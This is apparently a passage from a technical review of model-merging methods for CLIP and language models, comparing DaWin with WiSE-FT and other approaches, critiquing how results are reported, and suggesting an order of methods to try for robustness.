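| CLIP model | WiSE-FT tuned in-domain: ImageNet / shifted sets (%) | DaWin: ImageNet / shifted sets (%) |
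|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.1 / 51.0 | 78.7 / 54.4 |
| Medium | 83.5 / 64.2 | 83.4 / 66.9 |
| Large | 87.3 / 73.2 | 86.9 / 76.0 |

DaWin's gain of about three points on new image domains, with almost no loss on ImageNet, is measured against a share of the fine-tuned model that in-domain tuning had set too high. With the small model, the random shares centred on 0.5 had already reached 54.1% on the shifted sets, so nearly all of DaWin's gain there could come from using less of the fine-tuned model on average. Matching the share to the image mainly helped on ImageNet, where DaWin was 1.2 points better than the random shares.

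Each image passes through the base model, the fine-tuned model and the merged model, so DaWin needs three times the computation and about three times the memory. Oh and colleagues measured DaWin's total running time at less than twice that of WiSE-FT, but the WiSE-FT time includes the search for its share. A developer does that search only once, whereas DaWin needs the extra computation and memory for as long as the model is in use.

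DaWin also assumes that confidence is a good guide to which model is right. Oh and colleagues first correct both models' confidence using ImageNet validation data. Without that step, ImageNet accuracy fell to 76.6% and accuracy on the shifted sets to 54.0%. If a model is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar input, DaWin gives it more weight.

With eight experts for different image tasks, DaWin averaged 86.3%, against 72.6% for TIES. In that test the images arrived sorted by task, and DaWin built one merged model per task, so a mixed stream of inputs would be harder. All of these experiments used image classification, and the same formula may not work for a speech recogniser, which makes a long series of predictions for each recording.

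Other methods use unlabelled data to adjust the model itself. *AdaMMS* (2025) merges models that handle text and images, and chooses the merging coefficient by how consistent the generated answers are on unlabelled inputs from the target task. AdaMerging tunes its coefficients to make the merged model more confident on unlabelled test data. He and colleagues left it out of MergeBench, warning that in language models this could cause overconfidence and invented content. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the same danger for models that keep adapting in use, which can become confident in wrong answers and lose accuracy with no warning. It proposes running two models, relying more on whichever seems more reliable, and resetting the failing one to its original weights.

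### What a fair report should contain

A single score for each method leaves out most of what a reader needs. Wortsman and colleagues plot the whole curve from the base model to the fine-tuned one, which shows the trade-off at every setting. Merging studies could do the same by varying λ for each method. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, its advantage doesn't depend on a particular choice of λ.

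The same chart should show the base model and a jointly fine-tuned model, ideally one trained about as much as the experts. Without the base model, a reader can't tell whether a merge kept an ability or only lost less of it than another merge did.

New domains and other languages need separate scores, because new domains test transfer and other languages test retention. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for image models edited to recognise vehicles on snow. They score the edited model separately on blurred pictures of everything it could recognise before and on blurred pictures of vehicles on snow. Nearly every edit they tried lowered robustness on both.

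Papers should also state which data they used to choose the settings. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which presents a model for finding fashion products, chose its mix of base and fine-tuned weights using the same benchmarks on which it reported results. It reasonably argues that tuning one number carries little risk of overfitting. But its scores still show what a developer can achieve with labelled data from every test domain, which someone facing a new domain doesn't have.

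Finally, results should cover several training runs. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* repeated some of its experiments and found that OOD scores could vary a lot between runs even when in-domain scores barely changed. A one-point lead on an OOD test is therefore weak evidence if it comes from a single set of experts.

### What to try first

He and colleagues suggest starting with a soup, then trying task arithmetic or Localize-and-Stitch if there are validation data, and leaving TIES and DARE for those who can afford the tuning. Their order reflects accuracy on the experts' tasks and running time. For someone who also cares about robustness, a reasonable order is:

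1. **Test the base model and make a soup.** Compare them on the experts' domains and on public test sets for abilities that must survive. If the soup is good enough on both, stop there.
2. **Try TSV-M at its default settings.** It needs no tuning and specialised more than the soup on the Portuguese experts, but it needs a check on other languages.
3. **Sweep λ.** Use left-out domains to judge transfer and a sample of other languages or tasks to judge retention. When several values score about the same, take the smallest.
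4. **Label some data from the new domain.** Use them to tune one or two coefficients, with a minimum in-domain score.
5. **Choose the mix for each input.** This makes sense only if the extra computation is affordable and the models' confidence has proved reliable on data like those the merged model will meet.
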